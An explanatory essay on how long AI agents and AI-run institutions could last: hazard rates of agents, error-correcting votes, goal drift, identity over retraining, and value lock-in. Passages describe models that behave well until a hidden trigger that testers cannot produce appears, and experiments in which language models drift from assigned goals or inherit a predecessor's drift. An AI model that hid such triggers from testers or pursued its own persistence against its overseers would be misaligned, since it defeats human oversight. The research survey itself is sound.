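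*Maintenance closure* is the degree to which a system can make and repair everything it needs for its own upkeep. In 1980 a NASA summer study applied closure to a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. The first factory would weigh about 100 tonnes and copy itself in about a year. The designers thought it could make 90–96% of its own parts by mass. The rest, including microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth. These are called "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that a body needs but cannot make.

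At 96% closure, each new factory would need four tonnes of parts from Earth instead of 100, but this would do little to extend the factory's life if shipments stopped. If its imported chips last ten years, the factory stops working after about ten years, whether it can make 90% of its mass or 99%. Spare chips would keep it running longer, but each extra decade would take another full set, and the spares would have to survive in storage.

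The last few percent are also the hardest to make. A microchip weighs almost nothing, but making one takes extremely pure chemicals and some of the most complicated machines ever built. A chip factory would add thousands of new kinds of parts that the lunar base would also have to make, each at least as fast as it wore out.

Full closure is possible on a large enough scale, because the world economy makes every part of every data centre. That production relies on billions of people, so an AI system could last without them only if machines took over every essential step.

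The clearest evidence of automated upkeep so far concerns diagnosis. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that Google has used for six months in more than 50 clusters. When a machine fails its tests, the system combines a map of the machine's parts with sensor readings and error messages to identify which of more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty. It then prescribes a repair, such as unplugging and reconnecting a part. Downtime fell by 18.3% on machines with GPUs and by 16.1% on those with TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

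Human technicians still do the repairs, and experts take over the hardest cases. Experts also labelled many of the examples the system learned from. The system makes each technician more productive by improving diagnosis, but it doesn't make or fit spare parts, so it adds little to maintenance closure.

### The half-life of an agent's work

Even on perfect hardware, an agent can fail through its own mistakes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly involving software, and estimated how long each would take a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

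Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, with the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/T).

The horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. One would expect this if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

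Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. But a constant hazard makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was generally a quarter to a sixth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. A constant hazard also fitted human results poorly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

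In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

exp(−ln 2 × (t/T)ᵏ),

in which the hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37.

The difference matters most for very long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours:

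| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human-like curve (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The same agent could do tasks of up to 8.7 minutes with 99% reliability if its hazard were constant, but only tasks of up to about 31 seconds if k is 0.6. Neither figure is trustworthy, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord therefore calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

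### Whether the hazard really falls

A falling curve doesn't prove that agents become safer as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve could arise if every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others, as in the earlier example of a batch of machines of mixed quality. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao also proves that the curve could arise even if the hazard rose during every task.

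Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two attempts at one task will usually both succeed or both fail. Zhao used this to reanalyse METR's data and found signs of a rising hazard in nine of the ten leading models in the newer of two data sets. But none of the ten showed these signs when Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

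The analysis also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving a small language model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model also did worse when the same steps were part of a longer task.

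When Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and set the second half as a new task, the error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. The experiment used only two models and one kind of arithmetic, but it suggests that agents could work longer if someone divided their work into short pieces and checked each result.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to its extreme, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. An agent that made one mistake in every thousand moves would have less than a one in 10⁴⁵⁵ chance of finishing without an error.

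They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. It received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. Several copies answered independently until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

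1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one vote in a thousand were wrong, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. At this error rate, each extra vote in the lead makes it feasible to complete a task about a thousand times longer. If the lead kept growing logarithmically, even an endless task could have a chance of never failing, as in Sandberg and Armstrong's backup theorem. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) links the result to the theory of error-correcting codes, in which enough local checking stops errors from building up along a chain, although the voting differs in detail.

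Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and the copies don't all make the same mistake. Some moves had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded very long or badly formatted answers because they were more likely to be wrong. Discarding them also made it rarer for two copies to be wrong about the same move.

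The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because the researchers supplied the strategy, every move has one right answer, and a few lines of text contain everything the next copy needs. Most long projects require an agent to decide on the steps itself. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from agents that vote on how to divide up a problem, but so far only for multiplying large numbers.

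### Runs of 11 and 24 days

Teams of agents have since completed far less routine projects. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by Axiom Math staff took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages.

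These projects show that agents can make progress on one large goal for weeks. Proof-checking software helped by rejecting any step that didn't follow from the previous ones, an advantage that most work lacks. An agent that runs a business or a laboratory may not find out about a mistake until long afterwards.

A project can also last longer than any of the agents working on it, because a team can replace an agent that gets stuck, just as a cluster replaces a broken server. In both projects, people were there to redirect the work and keep the machines running. Neither project tested whether agents could keep going without people, or whether an agent's goals would stay the same over years.

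Two successes are also weak evidence about the risk of failure. Even if nothing fatal happened in the combined 35 days, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the hazard, if constant, was below about 8.6% a day. A team with a hazard of 8.6% a day would last about 12 days on average. The true risk may be far lower, but measuring it would take many more runs, including the failed ones that companies have less reason to publish.

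## Staying the same agent over time

A team of AI agents that works for a few weeks has little time to change, but an agent that lasts for centuries might become a different agent. If its weights never change, an attacker who finds an input that fools it can use that input against every copy for as long as the agent exists. If it keeps learning, it can adapt to such threats, but it may also undergo *goal drift*, an unintended change over time in what an agent pursues. After enough drift, the agent that people wanted to preserve is gone, even if its machines are still running.

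Eubanks describes a similar dilemma for self-copying space probes. Probes that build their offspring from raw materials could alter their own design. With too much variation, they may evolve into rivals of the civilisation that launched them, but with none they can't adapt to unexpected conditions. Eubanks suspects there may be no workable level in between.

### Three criteria of sameness

People can mean different things when they say an agent has stayed the same. *Same stored state* means its weights and memory match the original bit for bit. *Continuous descent* means a chain of versions links it to the original, with only a small change at each step. *Same goals* means it pursues what the original pursued, whatever its design.

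| | Same stored state | Continuous descent | Same goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradually retrained model | No | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Redesigned successor | No | No | Only if the designers manage to preserve them |

The backup meets every criterion when it restarts, but it lacks everything the running agent learned after the copy was made. It also starts to change as soon as it forms new memories. The redesigned successor might have a new architecture and weights trained from scratch. If the original agent's job was to protect a forest, a successor that protects it equally well may be enough. But a person who hoped to live on as a computer simulation would probably not accept a stranger with the same aims.

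The philosopher Derek Parfit analysed the human version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his account, a person is psychologically *connected* to an earlier self by direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or still holding a belief. The two are psychologically *continuous* if overlapping chains of strong connections join them, even if few direct links remain. A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing of being eight, but she remembers being 60, at 60 she remembered being 40, and so on.

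An agent retrained in small steps can stay continuous with the original while losing nearly all its connections to it. If it is retrained every month and each update preserves 99% of the remaining connections, half of them will be gone after 69 months and 99% after about 38 years.

For some of the links to last forever, the share lost in each update must shrink fast enough, as with the hazard rates earlier. If the first update destroyed 1% of the links, the second a quarter of that share, the third a ninth of it, and so on, about 98% would last forever. But the hundredth update could then destroy only one link in a million. The agent could keep learning only by adding memory, and an agent with finite memory would eventually run out of room.

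Copying causes a different difficulty, because if two backups start running at once, they can't both be the original, since they are two agents and it was one. But each has everything a single backup would have had. Parfit concluded from similar cases that psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them, are what matter in survival, rather than identity. On this view, restarting from a backup is about as good as never having stopped.

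Parfit's account gives goals no special place among the links that connect an agent to its earlier self. An agent that kept all its memories and skills but stopped caring about human safety would still be strongly connected. People who depend on an agent may therefore care most about its goals, while the agent, if it has interests, might also care about its memories.

### Being many or being smart

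Of the two survival strategies described earlier, Eubanks calls keeping varied copies "being many" and predicting danger "being smart". A lineage that survives by being many adapts by changing its mix of members, while a single system has to change itself.

In Eubanks's game, mentioned earlier, each turn is beneficial, neutral or deadly, and a player chooses whether to take part before knowing which it will be. To win, the player must take part in infinitely many beneficial turns and no deadly ones. A fire takes part in every turn, so the first deadly one puts it out. Players don't have to understand everything about their surroundings to win. If the even-numbered and prime-numbered turns are beneficial and the rest are deadly, a player who takes part only in even turns wins without knowing what a prime number is.

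But a single player can never be certain that a pattern will continue, so Eubanks argues that it must keep looking for more general rules and become more complex. It may also have to rewrite its own program. Eubanks imagines a robot with a "Rule Zero" against destroying itself. If the robot can change any of its rules, it can change that one too, and a harmless-looking change might lead it to drop Rule Zero years later.

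No general method can tell whether such a robot will ever delete Rule Zero. If one existed, someone could take any program P, build a robot that runs P and deletes Rule Zero if and only if P halts, and use the method to find out whether P halts. This would solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, which Eubanks also cites, extends the result to nearly every question about what programs will do, so it covers other goals as well as survival.

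This rules out a method that works for every possible program, but the robot needs to assess only the changes it is considering. It can reject any change it can't prove safe, so it will miss some harmless changes but never has to accept a dangerous one. Eubanks quotes the computer scientist Byron Cook, whose team hoped to build tools that could prove termination for 99.9% of programs written by people. The robot could reject any changes among the other 0.1% that a tool can't decide.

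To keep Rule Zero through a long series of changes, each version must also apply the same test to the next. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle to this. To trust a successor's proofs, an agent has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A checker that the robot can't rewrite avoids the obstacle, although the designers then have to trust the checker.

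Eubanks also proposes lowering a single system's chance of survival by Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly generated program halts. Ω is not a sensible estimate of the risk, because engineers don't write robots' programs at random and its value depends on the programming language.

Nobody knows how to write the required proofs for present AI systems. An engineer can prove that an update leaves a particular file unchanged, but a neural network has no known file that contains its goals, and nobody can yet express "its goals are unchanged" as a theorem about a trillion weights.

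### The case that goals could last for trillions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that an institution run by advanced AI could preserve almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It does not claim that such preservation is likely or desirable, and Finnveden and colleagues warn that an institution with bad values could become permanent in the same way.

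The essay first considers why past regimes failed to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years when Germany lost a war. Other regimes changed when their leaders died, or fell when their own soldiers turned against them. Copies of an AI system need not die, and soldiers that shared the regime's goals would have no reason to rebel. It is unclear how much difference ending ageing would make. The essay cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age.

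In their proposal, the institution stores its goals exactly, uses error correction to keep them intact, and spreads copies across the Earth and later across space. It regularly checks its AI systems, including new designs, against the stored original. It also needs enough military and economic power to stop anyone else from overthrowing it.

### How much storage it would take

A calculation that accompanies the essay estimates what it would take to preserve a petabyte for a billion years. It assumes that:

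- each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day, based on a reported error rate for computers' working memory
- flips are independent of one another, and the rate never changes
- once a day, every copy of a bit is compared and reset to the majority value, without mistakes
- someone keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware.

A billion years is about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. A single unprotected bit would flip more than five times on average, and would have only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. With three copies of each bit, the vote fails if two flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

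3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² = 7 × 10⁻²²

per day. A petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about two million of them would still be wrong after a billion years. With five copies, three must flip on the same day, and the probability falls to

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ = 3 × 10⁻³².

The chance that even one bit in the whole petabyte is lost is then about one in 10,000.

This protects against stray bit flips but not against an earthquake or a careless operator. The calculation therefore stores all five petabytes at each of five sites, for a total of 25 petabytes. It assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, independently of the others, and that someone notices and restores any lost data within a day. The probability that all five lose their data on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵, so the chance that at least one site always has the data is about 99.96%.

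Under the same assumptions, a trillion years would require only a little more storage. Seven copies of each bit at six sites, or 42 petabytes in total, would give about the same chance of success.

The results depend much more on the assumptions than on the number of copies. If restoring a site took a month instead of a day, all five sites would fail in the same month about once every four million years. The giant comet considered earlier, with a yearly probability of one in a hundred million, would leave the institution only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years. Colonies in other solar systems could protect against such disasters, but only if the institution could adapt enough to build them.

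### Checking an agent against its original

Storing a goal exactly doesn't ensure that anyone will follow it. An AI system running an institution has to learn about the world, and learning could change its goals even if the hardware never makes an error. Error correction can't prevent this, because it only ensures that the computer carries out the learning correctly.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an entire mind along with the goals. When a difficult question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of this mind, explains the situation and asks for a decision. It can also start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agree. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a mind can answer questions its makers never considered, whereas nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a modern technology.

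The institution could reset systems that do routine work to a tested state as often as it liked. A researcher or an engineer needs longer experience, so supervisors with less exposure to the subject would have to approve each new insight or design. If random influences made a few systems drift, a majority vote among many similar ones would overrule them. Voting wouldn't help if the original mind had a blind spot, because all its copies would share it.

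Older systems would test a new model in simulated emergencies before adopting it. Several testers working together might detect dangerous plans in a model only slightly more capable than they are, but they can't simulate everything. For example, multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but finding them from their product can be practically impossible. A model could behave well until it saw the factors of some famous large number, and no tester could produce that signal in advance. Finnveden and colleagues propose also inspecting the model's internal computations and supervising it closely whenever such an input appears.

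As a last resort, the institution could avoid any subject that made its copies disagree, or even halt all progress in philosophy and technology. This would reduce drift, but the institution would no longer adapt. A society that never changed could perhaps last for millions of years on Earth, but it might be unable to leave before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Lasting for trillions of years therefore requires at least some change.

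Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storage and physical security than about alignment (giving AI systems the intended goals) and preventing drift. They know of no convincing argument that complete stability is impossible, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside conflict with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

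### Goals that depend on knowledge

If an AI system kept its goals in a separate part of its memory, preserving that part would solve most of the problem. But human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that the same could be true of AGI. The economist Robin Hanson says there are many good reasons to doubt that AI systems will have separable values (*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, 2022). Starting fresh copies partly answers this objection, because it works even if nobody knows where the goals are. However, a copy has more chance to drift the longer it has to study before it can decide.

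Even a perfectly stored goal may become unclear as the world changes. Suppose an institution must ensure that all major decisions are made democratically, and people later learn to make thousands of digital copies of themselves. The stored goal doesn't specify whether each copy gets a vote. A fresh copy of the original mind would have to learn about digital copying before it could answer, and its answer might depend on how someone explained the copying.

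Finnveden and colleagues list some signs that such a judgement has gone wrong: it plainly contradicts the original goal, a less informed copy rejects it after hearing an accurate summary, or it changes when the copies hear the same arguments in a different order. These tests can expose many kinds of drift. But if the original mind had no settled view about digital voters, there is no correct answer to recover. The institution then has to make a new decision, and "same goals" is no longer a precise criterion.

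### Whether complex systems rot

Hanson also objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age physically, yet Hanson argues that it "consistently rots".

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson argues that systems which adapt to one set of conditions tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He explains this by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content, which is whatever people can change without disturbing the rest. As more content depends on an architecture, the architecture gets harder to change, until it is easier to start again. In a 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, Hanson still held that large programs inevitably rot.

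The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015). He attributes rot mainly to neglect, because software stops working when nobody updates it to match the systems around it. His counterexamples, which Hanson quotes, include the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. Programmers have modified both heavily for decades, and Lemire says that Linux has become thousands of times more flexible. Hanson replies that such programs lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem and didn't have to change.

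Lemire and Hanson describe different dangers, and a long-lived agent could face both. A stored original that nobody updates becomes less suited to a changing world, as neglected software does. An agent that adapts for thousands of years may become too rigid to adapt further. Linux has been maintained for only a few decades, which is too short a time to show whether careful maintenance would prevent this rigidity over a million years.

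Even if Hanson is right, rot may not prevent goals from lasting. The stored original doesn't become more rigid in storage, and an institution can use it to check a replacement built from scratch. The replacement wouldn't share the original's stored state or descend continuously from it, but it could have the same goals. Some lineages of organisms have adapted for hundreds of millions of years by replacing their members. The institution would still have to transfer its goals to an unfamiliar architecture every time, so the risk per replacement would have to keep falling for it to have any chance of lasting forever.

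### Competition and the direction of change

In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, the writer Holden Karnofsky considers another of Hanson's objections, that competition between societies would keep causing change. He argues that advanced technology could remove most other sources of instability, including death, natural disasters and the turnover of generations. In an extreme case, a government could run simulated people in a virtual world that reset itself whenever anything important changed. Military competition is harder to remove, but he thinks it might end if one power gained a decisive lead, if rivals divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements turned out to be easy to defend.

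Karnofsky adds that a society has endless opportunities to lock in its values, but may never be able to undo this once it does. Finnveden and colleagues argue similarly that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state will eventually enter one. By the same reasoning, a constant risk of death makes death certain eventually.

The conclusion depends on the stable state being permanent. Suppose a society has a one in 1,000 chance each year of becoming locked in, and a locked-in society has a one in a million chance each year of breaking free. In the long run, it would be locked in 99.9% of the time, but no set of values would last forever. Each lock-in would last a million years on average. Hanson expects even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

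### Measuring goal drift in language models

Experiments on goal drift have so far covered much shorter periods. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. Each model had one goal, such as making as much profit as possible, while news stories and emails put pressure on it to pursue a conflicting one, such as reducing carbon emissions. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change goals. The test lasted 30 steps, each representing three months, and the researchers ran it with 20 different sets of random conditions.

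The drift score is the difference between a model's behaviour under pressure and its behaviour in a run without pressure. A model that put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. All four models drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. A more forceful instruction reduced drift in every model, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest test.

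Newer models drift less under the same kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran ten simulations per test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps, the newer models showed only minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. The new model could see the original goal and the earlier agent's history. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. This is a problem for any scheme where agents hand long projects to one another, because a new agent may adopt its predecessor's mistakes from the records it has to read.

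In another test, the earlier agent followed a temporary goal of reducing emissions for 32 steps and was then supposed to return to maximising profit. After taking over, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old low-emission stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

A further test shows that whether an agent has "drifted" depends on whose intentions it is judged against. After 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the original instructions from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They failed to follow their new instructions, but if staying the same agent means keeping the same goals, they stayed closer to their earlier selves than the models that switched.

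These results are weak evidence about whether agents would drift over centuries, let alone millions of years. Each newer model completed 300 steps under pressure without lasting drift. Even if those steps were independent trials, they would show only that the chance of drift was below about 1% per step, with 95% confidence. At 1%, half of agents would drift within 69 steps, or about 17 simulated years. Showing that drift happens less than once in a million simulated years would take about 12 million steps without drift.

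The models' weights also stayed fixed in both experiments, and the models could reread their goal in written instructions at every step. An agent that kept retraining itself could come to understand those instructions differently. That kind of change matters most over long periods, and neither experiment measured how often it would happen.
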